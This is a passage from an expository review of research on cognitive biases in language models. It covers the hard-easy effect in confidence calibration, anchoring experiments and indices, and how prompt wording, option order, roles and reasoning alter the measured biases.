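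For judges between these extremes, Merkle used a model in which a person has an accurate inner probability t of being right on each question and reports it with a random error of variance σ². If all the tests draw their questions from the same pool, the effect appears whenever σ² is smaller than the average of t(1 − t), which measures how much luck affects the answers. Estimates of σ² for people run from about .015 to .03, well below the average of .167 that results when t is spread evenly between .5 and 1. The effect would disappear only if people were nearly certain about almost every question, in which case researchers would have little reason to ask for their confidence.

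Merkle concludes that the hard-easy effect "tells us nothing about the 'goodness' of a judge". This holds for the presence of the effect, but its size can still be informative. Dividing the covariance by var(d) gives the slope:

slope = corr(d, f) × sd(f) / sd(d) − 1

A judge who pays no attention has a slope of −1 regardless of test length. For a perfect judge, the slope depends on how much of the difference between tests is luck. If the tests really differ in difficulty, with a standard deviation of 14 points around an average of 75%, a perfect judge's slope would be about −.15 with 50 questions per test and about −.01 with 1,000. A slope from long tests of known difficulty shows how closely a model's confidence follows difficulty, but knowing only that the model shows the hard-easy effect reveals almost nothing about it.

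### The case for a real insensitivity

Other psychologists held that people really do respond too little to difficulty. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky published the best-known version of this view in 1992, though Tversky had already summarized it in *Decision Under Conflict* (1990). They distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how much it can be trusted). In a letter of recommendation, for example, strength is the warmth of the letter and weight is the credibility of the writer. They argued that people attend too much to strength and too little to weight, which would make them overconfident when evidence is extreme but unreliable, and underconfident when it is moderate but reliable.

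Suppose that a coin favours either heads or tails, by 60 to 40, and you have to say which. Three heads in three tosses make it 77% likely that the coin favours heads. Eleven heads in 17 tosses look like weaker evidence but make it 88% likely. In Griffin and Tversky's experiments with problems like this, people overestimated the probability when the sample was small and lopsided, and underestimated it when the sample was large and more even. Participants showed a similar pattern when they predicted choices in a series of games. They were clearly overconfident about the choices of someone they had met only briefly, but slightly underconfident about their own.

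The coin problems are stronger evidence than a quiz because the laws of probability determine the right answer. Accuracy doesn't have to be estimated from a limited number of questions, so luck can't affect both the measured difficulty and the measured overconfidence. Random errors near the ends of the scale could still contribute to the effect.

Griffin and Tversky also used the hard-easy effect to defend a general overconfidence bias. Gigerenzer and colleagues had found overconfidence on ordinary quiz questions, where people got 53% right, but not on randomly drawn pairs of cities, where they got 72% right. Griffin and Tversky replied that the city questions might have been easier. Their own study used randomly drawn questions on harder topics, such as education levels in American states, and found overconfidence. But people got only 49% of the education questions right, so they could hardly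 have been underconfident on the half-range scale. Juslin and colleagues found no study with randomly drawn questions in which people got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident.

Suantak, Bolger and Ferrell (1996) argued for a different account, based on signal detection theory. In their account, people feel more or less confident about each answer and use cut-offs to turn that feeling into a number, so that a feeling above a certain level becomes "80%". When the questions get harder, answers given with the same feeling are right less often, but people do not move their cut-offs far enough.

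Merkle points out that "insensitivity to difficulty" can be just another name for the fact that confidence varies less than accuracy, without explaining it. There is also evidence that people can tell how difficult a test is. In Gigerenzer and colleagues' experiments, participants were fairly good at estimating how many questions they had answered correctly on both easy and hard sets, even though they were overconfident in their individual answers on the hard sets.

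### The effect across models' question sets

Michael and colleagues describe "a powerful hard-easy effect" in the 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which were 88% confident and 79% correct overall. On the law-school logic puzzles, one of six question sets, the models were on average 84% confident and got 59% right. On the reading passages, another of the sets, they were slightly less confident, at 82%, but got 94% right.

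However, difficulty doesn't explain all the differences in confidence between these sets, which also differ in other ways. On true-or-false trivia, the models got 82% right, well above the level at which people usually shift from overconfidence to underconfidence, but they were 92% confident. They were also less underconfident on the science questions than on the reading passages, although they got slightly more of the science questions right.

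The set for detecting false answers can't show a hard-easy effect. The researchers supplied the answers, 52% of which were true, and told each model that the answers were its own. They therefore determined the recorded accuracy of 52%, which would have been 80% if they had made 80% of the answers true. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence of 96% on this set shows that it accepted nearly every answer, which is a serious failing but is unrelated to how it responds to harder questions.

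### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues devised a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. Each question gives an American's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A 20-year margin makes the task easy, particularly if the person is already 80, and a one-year margin makes it very hard.

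No one needs to wait for anybody to die, because the United States Social Security Administration publishes life tables. For each sex and each age i, they give the probability qᵢ that someone who reaches that age will die before the next birthday. A person who is now a years old dies at age i by surviving every year up to i and then dying:

P(death at age i) = (1 − qₐ) × (1 − qₐ₊₁) × … × (1 − qᵢ₋₁) × qᵢ

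The true probability that a guess is right is the sum of these values over the ages within the margin. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman is 100 and the yearly risk of death is 35% at 100, 38% at 101 and 40% at 102. A guess of 101 with a one-year margin is right if she dies at any of these ages, which has a probability of .35 + (.65 × .38) + (.65 × .62 × .40), or about 76%.

With the one-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With the 20-year margin, it averaged 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. The models went from about 25 points of overconfidence to about 12 of underconfidence as the questions got easier.

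For each model, Michael and colleagues also fitted a line relating overconfidence to difficulty, which they defined as one minus the true probability that the best possible guess would be right. A hard-easy effect gives this line a positive slope, because overconfidence rises with difficulty. The slopes averaged 0.168 for the five models they classed as reasoning models and 0.732 for the other six, which they classed as chat models. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering.

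Two extreme cases show what these numbers mean. Suppose a model always says 60%. When the true probability is 90%, it is underconfident by 30 points, and when the true probability is 10%, it is overconfident by 50. Difficulty and the overconfidence score have both risen by 80 points, so the slope is 1. A model that always stated the true probability would have a slope of 0. Between these extremes, the slope is roughly the share of each change in difficulty that is not matched by a change in confidence.

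This reading holds only if the models' guesses were nearly as good as possible, and they were. The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time on average, and 10 of the 11 models scored between 53% and 55%. So when the true probability fell by ten points, the chat models lowered their confidence by a little under three points on average, and the reasoning models by about eight. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, had a slope of 0.996. Its confidence averaged 80% and bore almost no relation to how hard the question was.

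### What LifeEval rules out

LifeEval avoids lucky and unlucky tests by using life tables to get the exact probability that a guess is right. A perfect judge would therefore have a slope of exactly zero instead of a small negative one. Difficulty also depends only on the tables, not on the model's answers, so an error in one measurement can't affect the other. The questions cover ages and margins systematically, so nobody could have picked them for being tricky.

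The ends of the scale can still produce a hard-easy effect. When the true probability is 9.6%, a model can be too high by 90 points but too low by less than ten, and near 92% the reverse holds. In people, Juslin and colleagues attributed 0.22 of the slope to such errors, which is more than the reasoning models' entire average. Their estimate comes from a scale starting at 50%, so the comparison is rough, but a slope as small as 0.168 needn't mean that a model misjudges difficulty. The errors would have to be much larger to produce the chat models' slope of 0.732.

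Regression also remains, in the form that Juslin and colleagues considered more genuine. If a model has only a vague idea of how hard a question is, its confidence will stay closer to its usual level. This can be sensible for a person facing an unfamiliar quiz, and Moore and Healy explained the effect in people along these lines. It is less justified in LifeEval, where the question states the margin. A model needs almost no knowledge of life tables to see that a guess is more likely to be within 20 years than within one.

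The gap between reasoning and chat models is therefore better evidence about the models than the presence of the effect, though the "reasoning" and "chat" labels don't fully explain the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a slope of 0.192, while the other five chat models averaged 0.84. Some models may also have known the answers. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the two lowest slopes and seemed to use specific figures from the life tables in about 71% of their responses. Remembering the tables can't be the only explanation for low slopes, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of 0.180 but seemed to use such figures in only one of 751 responses.

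Michael and colleagues call regression toward the mean the most economical account of the effect in people, and they attribute the models' effect to the same cause, which is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. They then argue that the parallel between AI and human judgment "sheds light on its origins". But Merkle proved that a noisy signal of almost any origin produces the effect, so the parallel can't show that the noise has the same source in people and models. No people took LifeEval in the study, so there is also no human slope to compare with the models'.

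### An earlier test, and the comparison with people

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that models were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. Michael and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that "documenting the presence of hard-easy effects in AI confidence is novel". They cite the earlier paper, but only for the general point that neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Their study does add a larger number of models and, more importantly, a test that varies only difficulty and supplies the true probabilities.

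Xu and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all from 2024, on physics, chemistry and biology questions at high-school, college and expert level. They compared several ways of measuring confidence. In one, the model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer. In another, which they call answer-free confidence estimation, the model read ten questions and estimated how many it could get right, then answered them in response to a separate prompt.

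GPT-4o got 95% of the high-school biology questions right, and its ratings of its own answers had a calibration error of three points. On expert chemistry it got 35% right, and the error was 48.5 points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, as seems likely, its average confidence on expert chemistry was still above 80%. Accuracy therefore fell by 60 points while confidence fell by perhaps 15. Luck can't account for a gap that large, so the model's confidence really did fail to follow difficulty, at least when asked for in this way.

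Leaving out the answers reduced GPT-4o's error on expert chemistry to 16 points, and its confidence followed difficulty more closely. The paper reports that GPT-4o's average error fell by 58%, but this figure comes from Claude 3 Sonnet's averages. The results listed for GPT-4o give a reduction of about 43%.

For the other two models, the method mostly lowered confidence on hard and easy questions alike. This helped on hard questions, where the models had been overconfident, and hurt on easy ones. On college biology, Llama 3's calibration error rose from 1 point to 17, and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 4 to 17. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) similarly suspected that the few successful attempts to reduce people's overconfidence had worked by steering their responses, without improving their sense of how much they knew. Lowering average confidence can bring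 the overconfidence score to zero without changing the slope.

Xu and colleagues also conclude that models are less sensitive to difficulty than people, and suggest that a different mechanism underlies the models' confidence. Their human data come from Moore and Healy's experiments, but the original questions were not available, so the models answered different ones. This makes the comparison of slopes weak, because a slope depends on how much accuracy varies between the question sets as well as on the judge. Even if the questions were identical, people and models might find different ones hard.

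The two studies thus draw nearly opposite lessons from the same pattern, with one stressing how models resemble people and the other how they differ. Giving LifeEval to people could help resolve this disagreement, because the true probabilities would be the same for people and models, and a perfect judge of either kind would have a slope of zero.

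## Anchoring: when a number in the question is a bias and when it is information

An anchoring experiment measures the difference between two groups' estimates, so unlike LifeEval, it doesn't need true answers. In the best-known example, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage.

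The experimenters had rigged the wheel to stop at either 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

### The anchoring index

A shift of 20 percentage points is hard to compare with a shift of 300 metres in guesses about a mountain. In 1995 Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed dividing the difference between the two medians by the difference between the two anchors. For the African question this gives

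anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

Jacowitz and Kahneman also standardized the choice of anchors. A separate calibration group estimated each quantity without seeing an anchor. They used the 15th percentile of these estimates as the low anchor and the 85th as the high one, so both were numbers that some people would have given anyway. Their participants' anchoring index was about 0.49. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual human range as 0.4 to 0.6.

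This method is hard to apply to a model. A researcher can ask the model for estimates without an anchor, but if it gives the same answer every time, the 15th and 85th percentiles are equal and computing the index requires dividing by zero. Researchers therefore often set the anchors at some multiple of the true answer. A model and a group of people may then both have an index of 0.5 even though their anchors differed greatly in how plausible they seemed.

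### Explanations of anchoring in people

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, move toward a more plausible value and stop too soon. If they were right, people who try harder should adjust further. But Huang and colleagues point to evidence that rewards and warnings don't reliably reduce anchoring.

In 1997 Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed selective accessibility instead. To decide whether the percentage is above 65, a person considers whether it could be 65 and recalls facts that fit, such as how many countries Africa has. Those facts are still on her mind when she makes her own estimate. On this account, the comparison question causes much of the anchoring effect. A number about the same quantity should therefore have more effect than an unrelated number, and thinking of reasons against the anchor should weaken it.

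Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued in 2012 that an anchor can distort how people use the response scale without changing what they believe. Someone who has just considered a wolf's weight in pounds may give a lower number of pounds for a giraffe without imagining a smaller giraffe. If so, the effect should disappear when she answers on a different scale, for example by choosing an object that weighs as much as the giraffe.

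The simplest explanation is that people take the anchor as a hint. Few people would ask whether something is above 65% unless 65% were a reasonable guess. If this were the whole explanation, a number from an expert should have a large effect and a number from a wheel should have none. The wheel's number did affect estimates in the African study, which counts against this as a complete explanation.

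### Which predictions can be tested on a model

The hint explanation is the easiest to test, because researchers only have to change the sentence that says where the number came from. They can also test parts of selective accessibility by removing the comparison question or asking for reasons against the anchor. However, they can't use reaction times the way psychologists do to infer what is on a person's mind. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, note that a model's response time depends on the length of the prompt and not on its content. For other effects, they used the probability of the correct answer instead of response time.

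If anchoring results from insufficient adjustment, a model should anchor less when it reasons for longer. But longer reasoning also adds text other than the anchor to the context window, so a smaller effect would fit several explanations.

Scale distortion has a similar problem. If anchoring disappears when the anchor is in pounds and the answer in kilograms, the model may just have been repeating the numeral, which no longer fits the new unit. The numeral itself also affects people. Wong and Kwong found in 2000 that 7,300 metres and 7.3 kilometres had different anchoring effects, although they are the same length.

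Huang and colleagues tried some of these changes on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Telling the models to think carefully barely changed the index (from 0.39 to 0.37 for Llama and from 0.46 to 0.47 for Qwen). Asking them to reconsider their answer left Llama at 0.37 but raised Qwen to 0.56, the opposite of what insufficient adjustment predicts. Asking them to set out their own criteria for the answer before estimating again lowered the index to 0.31 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen. Setting out criteria resembles thinking of reasons against the anchor, so the drop fits selective accessibility. But the extra text may also have weakened the anchor's effect.

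### The early contradiction

Shaki and colleagues found no anchoring in text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. They reasoned that people anchor only when they don't know the answer, and that GPT-3 could already answer the usual questions correctly, such as how many countries Africa has. So they gave it lines of computer code and had it estimate the length of a random string of 40 to 60 symbols. An earlier line set a variable to a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90).

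GPT-3's estimates averaged 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones. In another version, the earlier line gave the length of a different string, which made the anchor more relevant. The estimates then averaged 45.8 after short strings and 42.0 after long ones, a small shift away from the anchor. Dividing the difference between these means by the average distance between the anchors gives an index of −0.06.

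Some studies of the next models found the usual effect. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) cites Suri and colleagues, who compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people, and Lou and Sun, who also tested GPT-4o. But *A Warning for AI Biases at Work* describes a preregistered experiment in which GPT-4's estimates moved away from the anchor. In that experiment, the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated how often the stock market had gone up, with 1,000 runs per condition.

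The studies used the name "anchoring" for different paradigms, so this history does not show that GPT-3 lacked a bias that its successors acquired. Shaki and colleagues did not ask whether the string was longer or shorter than the anchor, and a variable in a program gives no hint about an unrelated string. Selective accessibility and the hint explanation would both predict little or no effect in people under those conditions.

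### Eleven models and the human range

Huang and colleagues compared 11 models released by 2025 on the same set of questions. They wrote the questions with help from DeepSeek-R1, one of the models they tested. Sixty questions followed the two-step procedure. For example, the researchers might ask a model whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, then ask it to estimate the number with the anchor and its first answer still in the conversation. They asked each question 100 times with each anchor, or 30 times for Qwen3. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the index was above 0.4.

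In 40 other questions, the number was plainly irrelevant. For example, one prompt said that a slot machine had stopped on 114 and then asked for the weight of a pelican. The researchers compared answers with and without the sentence containing the number, and counted a question as anchored if the answers differed significantly and by more than 20% on average.

| Model | Index, two-step questions | Anchored, two-step questions | Anchored, irrelevant number |
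|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 48% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.59 | 59% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.50 | 50% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 | 43% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.39 | 39% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

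Huang and colleagues conclude that most of the models anchor as much as people or more, but the majority is narrow, at six of the 11. Two were above the human range and four were inside it. The other five, including GPT-4o and both reasoning models, were below it. The reasoning models had the lowest anchoring indices, but they are also much larger than most of the others, and GPT-4o came close to them without a separate reasoning phase.

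The comparison with people has a more serious flaw. On some questions the models' answers moved away from the anchor, which gives a negative index, and Huang and colleagues dropped the minus sign before averaging. If a model has an index of +0.3 on one question and −0.3 on another, its average is zero, but dropping the minus sign makes it 0.3. A model whose answers merely varied a lot could therefore look anchored, and the reversed effect in GPT-4 would also have counted as anchoring.

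The results for irrelevant numbers have the same weakness, because a change in either direction counted. They also lack a control sentence with no number, such as one saying only that a slot machine had stopped, so the effect of the number can't be separated from the effect of a distracting sentence. Even so, the larger models were much less affected by the slot-machine sentences than by the two-step questions. Either the relevance of the anchor or the comparison question could explain this, since the two sets differed in both.

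### Shifts in the whole distribution

Most studies sample a model's answers and compare medians. Valencia-Clavijo instead calculated the probability that a model assigned to each of the 101 answers from "0%" to "100%", then averaged the answers weighted by those probabilities. This method detects a shift even when the most likely answer stays the same.

The six models were small and already old in 2025, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. They answered five variants of the African question, such as ones about Asian or French-speaking countries, after a spinner or similar device had produced 10 or 65. The typical shift across models was 7.2 points, compared with 20 in people. Dividing the models' shift by the 55 points between the anchors gives an index of about 0.13. The shifts remained mostly positive with other pairs of anchors 55 points apart.

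Individual results varied widely. Llama 2's average answer rose by 46 points on the question about European Union members and fell by six on the one about English-speaking countries. On the original African question, which Valencia-Clavijo left out of the totals because it might have been in the models' training data, Llama 2's average went from 0.1% to 63%. This shift is larger than the distance between the anchors, so the index is above 1. But 0.1% is well below the low anchor, so Llama 2 wasn't simply copying the anchor.

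GPT-2's apparent anchoring is doubtful for a different reason. The model seems to have had almost no estimate for an anchor to distort, only a slight preference for some numerals over others. On the question about Asian countries, its average moved from 40% to 53%, which looks like moderate anchoring. But the intervals that Valencia-Clavijo reports imply that its answers had a standard deviation of about 32 points with the low anchor, and picking numbers uniformly at random from 0 to 100 would give 29.

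Valencia-Clavijo also tried to trace the shift to parts of the prompt. He divided each prompt into four fields: the scene with the spinner, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor itself. For each of the eight ways to include or leave out the other three fields, he measured how much adding the anchor changed the log-probability of an answer. The average of the eight changes is called a Banzhaf value, after a method for measuring the power of voters. He then averaged these values over all 101 answers and compared the results for the high and low anchors.

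The two measures often disagreed. In GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, the high anchor raised the estimates on every question but usually had a lower average Banzhaf value than the low anchor. An anchor of 65 that makes answers near 65 more likely and answers near 10 less likely can have an average value of zero, because the gains and losses cancel. The average measures whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely, but anchoring depends on which percentages it favors. Separate values for each answer would be more informative.

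### The anchor as evidence

All of these studies treat a shift toward the anchor as an error, but Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, objects that the shift may be the best use of the available information. When Bose tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the anchoring index was exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and about 1 on invented quantities. For an invented quantity, the anchor is the only number the model has to go on.

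A simple statistical model shows how much a rational judge should move. Suppose that she has her own estimate and treats the anchor as a second, independent estimate. If the errors of both follow a bell curve, the best combination gives the anchor a weight of

w = v(own) / [v(own) + v(anchor)]

where v is the variance, a measure of how uncertain each estimate is. Changing the anchor from low to high then moves her answer by w times the distance between the anchors, so her anchoring index is exactly w. If she knows the answer, v(own) is zero and so is the index. If she knows nothing and trusts the source, the index is close to 1. Any value between these can be rational, depending on what she knows and how reliable the source is.

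An anchoring index of 0.5 can therefore reflect a reasonable inference from the number in the question rather than a bias. When Malberg and colleagues ask whether a manager intends to allocate more than 87% of a budget, a reader could reasonably infer that large shares are normal in that company. A reader might likewise infer from Huang and colleagues' question about fjords that 2,500 is roughly right.

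The wheel of fortune is supposed to rule out the possibility that the anchor is informative. A random number contains no information about Africa, so v(anchor) is infinite and the right weight is zero. People's index of 0.36 is the weight the formula would give to an adviser whose typical error was about 1.3 times their own.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) applied this reasoning to recent models by attributing the same numbers to an unrelated random-number generator in one prompt and to a reliable reference source in another. The anchors were 1.5 times the true answer and the true answer divided by 1.5. Because the anchors were ratios of the true answer, Jhang calculated the index from logarithms. If the true answer is 90, the anchors are 135 and 60, and estimates of 99 and 81 give an index of ln(99/81) / ln(135/60), or about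 0.25.

With random anchors, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average anchoring indices. The index was 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model run without a reasoning phase. The effect was not significantly above zero for Sonnet 5.5 or gpt-oss-120b, but this doesn't prove there was none. Jhang dropped the planned tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash because both models could already answer too many of the questions. Most of the questions came from Huang and colleagues, who had chosen them to be unfamiliar to 2025 models.

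The low figures for the strongest models are therefore weak evidence that they are immune to anchoring, since a person who knows the answer won't anchor either. Qwen3-8B's result can't be a sensible use of evidence, because the prompt said that the number was random. But its index of 0.95 is far above the human range, and a model that almost repeats the number may have made no estimate of its own. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's index fell to 0.34, while that of gpt-oss-120b rose to 0.20. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) combined design choices like this one into 2,430 versions of an anchoring test.

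Even when an anchor is random, a model has more reason than a person to treat it as information. Tversky and Kahneman's participants saw the wheel turn, while a model only reads a sentence about a wheel, and most numbers in the exercises and word problems in its training data are there for a reason. A researcher can check this by asking the model, in a separate call, whether the number is informative about the answer. If the reply is no and the model's estimates still shift, the shift isn't due to the model mistaking the number for information.

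### A test with graded knowledge

Bose suggests a better test, which has not yet been run, using questions on which the model's knowledge varies from none to complete. The questions could be about the populations of places. A model has probably learned the population of Paris, and probably has rough information about a medium-sized town and less about a village. It can have none about a town the researcher invented.

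The researcher would first ask the model for each population many times without an anchor, to see how accurate the estimates are and how much they vary. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Owusu and Feldman suggesting that both matter: models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong, but followed them when they were accurate and unsure. The researcher would then add high and low anchors in new calls, attributing some to a random generator and others to a reliable source. The possible explanations predict different anchoring indices.

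| What the model does | Source of the anchor | No knowledge | Partial knowledge | Complete knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the number as evidence | Reliable | Near 1 | Falls as knowledge grows | 0 |
| Weighs the number as evidence | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anchors as people do | Random | Above 0 | Above 0, but well below 1 | 0 |
| Repeats the number when it has no answer | Random | Near 1 | 0 on some questions, near 1 on others | 0 |

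The most informative test combines partial knowledge with a random anchor. People who know something about Africa and the United Nations still move their estimates part of the way toward a number from a wheel. Bose's results for gpt-oss-120B cover only the two extremes of knowledge, where weighing evidence and repeating the number can produce the same answer.

The researcher would need to examine each question separately, because an average can make a model that repeats numbers look human. If a model ignores the anchor on half the questions and repeats it on the other half, its average index is 0.5, in the middle of the human range. Huang and colleagues' results are compatible with this all-or-nothing pattern. For 10 of their 11 models, the average index is within 0.04 of the share of questions they counted as anchored, which would happen if the index were close to 0 or 1 on every question.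 A smoother spread of values could produce similar averages, so the match is only suggestive.

Even the median for a single question can be misleading if some of the model's answers repeat the anchor and others ignore it. Examining the whole distribution of answers, as Valencia-Clavijo does, would help distinguish this occasional copying from partial movement toward the anchor. Copying would produce two peaks, one at the model's usual answer and one at the anchor, while partial movement would shift a single peak.

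## How prompt wording and researchers' choices change the result

An anchoring experiment changes one number and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. The researcher still has to choose a label for the question, an order for the options and a way to ask for the answer. Psychologists testing people can often make these choices by personal preference, but with a language model the choices can determine whether an effect appears at all.

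### Why a model reacts to details that people ignore

A language model continues the exact text it receives, so changing a label from "Question:" to "QUESTION -" can change its answer. A person would take in the same question either way and would be unlikely to remember the label by the time they answered. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing only the preceding text made the same answers look overconfident instead of underconfident. The format may even carry information, since lettered options under a heading in capitals probably come from an exam more often than from a chat. Developers tune assistants to respond to what a prompt means, but the training doesn't guarantee that two prompts with the same meaning get the same answer.

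In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the capitalization in prompts, the punctuation after a label, the spacing between fields, and whether the options began with (A), [A] or a Roman numeral. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap they found was 76 points. The differences persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after training to follow instructions.

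Prompt formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt doesn't make a comparison fair. Sclar and colleagues compared two Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. In about 14% of the cases where one model did better by at least two points, switching to another format put the other model ahead by at least two points. These models are now several generations old, so the result is a reason to check current models for the same effect, but not an estimate of how sensitive they will be.

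### The order of the options

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024. The models answered one set of opinion questions, such as whether the average American family's standard of living would get better, stay about the same or get worse. They picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with the 36.8% expected by chance for this mix of questions.

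In another test, the models judged which of two AI-written answers was better, then judged the same pair in reverse order. Reversing the order changed the choice for 30% of the pairs with GPT-4o mini, 56% with Llama and 66% with Qwen. A judge who flipped a coin each time would change its choice for about 50% of the pairs, so Llama's figure could reflect near-indifference between similar answers. The first-option figures are much harder to explain by near-indifference.

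People also give extra weight to what comes first, but these tests had no human participants, so they can't show how models and people compare. In a bias experiment, a model's preference for the first option looks like a cognitive bias when the biased answer comes first, and like resistance to the bias when that answer comes last. Shuffling the options separates the order preference from the bias.

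### Roles in the system prompt

Many experiments begin with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message and often assigns the model a role. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023, revised February 2026), Horton, Filippas and Manning show how much a role can matter. They asked five models what guaranteed amount would be worth as much as a given chance of winning $50. People tend to value a small chance at more than its average payoff and a large chance at less.

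The three more capable models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model, mostly answered with the average payoff. Their answers showed the human pattern most clearly when the prompt described the respondent as "very bad at math". A researcher could therefore report either a human bias in these models or its near absence by changing one sentence of the prompt. With the "bad at math" description included, the answers arguably show what the models have learned about such people rather than a bias of their own.

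### More detail, less detail

In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of prompt detail on a much larger scale. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios for eight biases, then filled in each scenario in 25 ways and wrote every resulting prompt at five levels of detail. The 45 models they tested gave 2,887,500 responses.

The share of answers consistent with a bias, averaged over the eight biases, ranged from 17.8% for o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model. For single biases, it ranged from 0% for Gemma 2 27B on confirmation bias to 87% for Qwen2.5 1.5B on framing.

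The table shows how two of the biases and the overall average changed with the level of detail. Availability bias means judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, and overattribution means explaining behaviour by a person's character when circumstances may be the cause.

| Level | What the prompt adds | Availability | Overattribution | All eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
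| 1 | Little beyond the question | 27.8% | 33.3% | 39.0% |
| 2 | Context and a clear statement of the task | 17.9% | 41.5% | 36.8% |
| 3 | A list of steps | 13.2% | 47.7% | 35.6% |
| 4 | A description of a good answer | 12.9% | 45.3% | 34.5% |
| 5 | True background information | 13.4% | 46.1% | 34.5% |

More detailed prompts cut availability bias by more than half but raised overattribution by up to 14 points. (The abstract gives the increase as up to 8.8%, which doesn't match these averages.) Neither change is visible in the overall average. The levels also differ in more than detail, because from level 3 upward the prompts often include instructions to consider each option carefully or to be objective and fair. A psychologist would treat such instructions as a separate condition.

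The percentages are hard to interpret as rates of bias. Knipper and colleagues counted the answers that matched a bias but did not subtract how often the same answers appear when the scenario lacks the detail meant to trigger it, so a model that picked options at random would score well above zero. Some of the "biased" answers are defensible. In one example, one person wears overalls and the other dress pants, and the reader has to say which is the therapist and which the electrician. The researchers count it as bias to say the person in dress pants is the therapist, because either person could be, but clothing is evidence of occupation. Representativeness, the bias this example illustrates, had the highest rate of the eight biases.

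Telling a model to be objective doesn't reliably reduce bias. Huang, Zhang and colleagues told models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts, then checked how often their answers matched those they gave without a bias trigger. Agreement rose by 6.6 percentage points for framing effects but fell by 21 points for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue rewards that come soon. The fall needn't mean the models became more biased, since the instruction may have changed their answers for unrelated reasons.

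The opinion questions showed the largest improvement, after the researchers added a note that the options were in random order. But in their example, the version with the note also lists the options in a different order, so the note may not have caused the improvement. Their score for position independence is also flawed, because it is highest when a model picks the first option half the time. A model with no position preference would pick it 36.8% of the time and score only 0.74 out of 1.

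Leaving a detail out of the prompt can also change the result. Horton and colleagues had 43 models act as an employer who must hire one of two dishwashers, with or without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The minimum wage raised the hired worker's pay by $1.31 an hour when the prompt didn't mention typical pay, and by $1.98 when it gave $12 as the typical rate. Without a stated rate, a model may infer one from what the applicants ask for. The minimum wage changes what they ask for, so the experiment may change the model's estimate of typical pay along with the minimum wage. Horton and colleagues add that human employers would probably make the same inference.

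### Permission to reason first

A prompt can ask for an immediate answer or let the model write out its reasoning first. In Knipper and colleagues' study, 40% of the answers from Qwen2.5 32B were consistent with a framing bias, compared with 18% for QwQ 32B, a reasoning model of the same size from the same developer. This comparison gives some idea of the difference that reasoning first makes.

Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps specifically with framing, but for this pair of models the rate for representativeness also fell, from 60% to 41%. Training may account for much of both differences, because the comparison is between two models rather than two prompts. Huang, Bie and colleagues changed only the prompt, and found that telling two small models to think carefully barely affected their anchoring.

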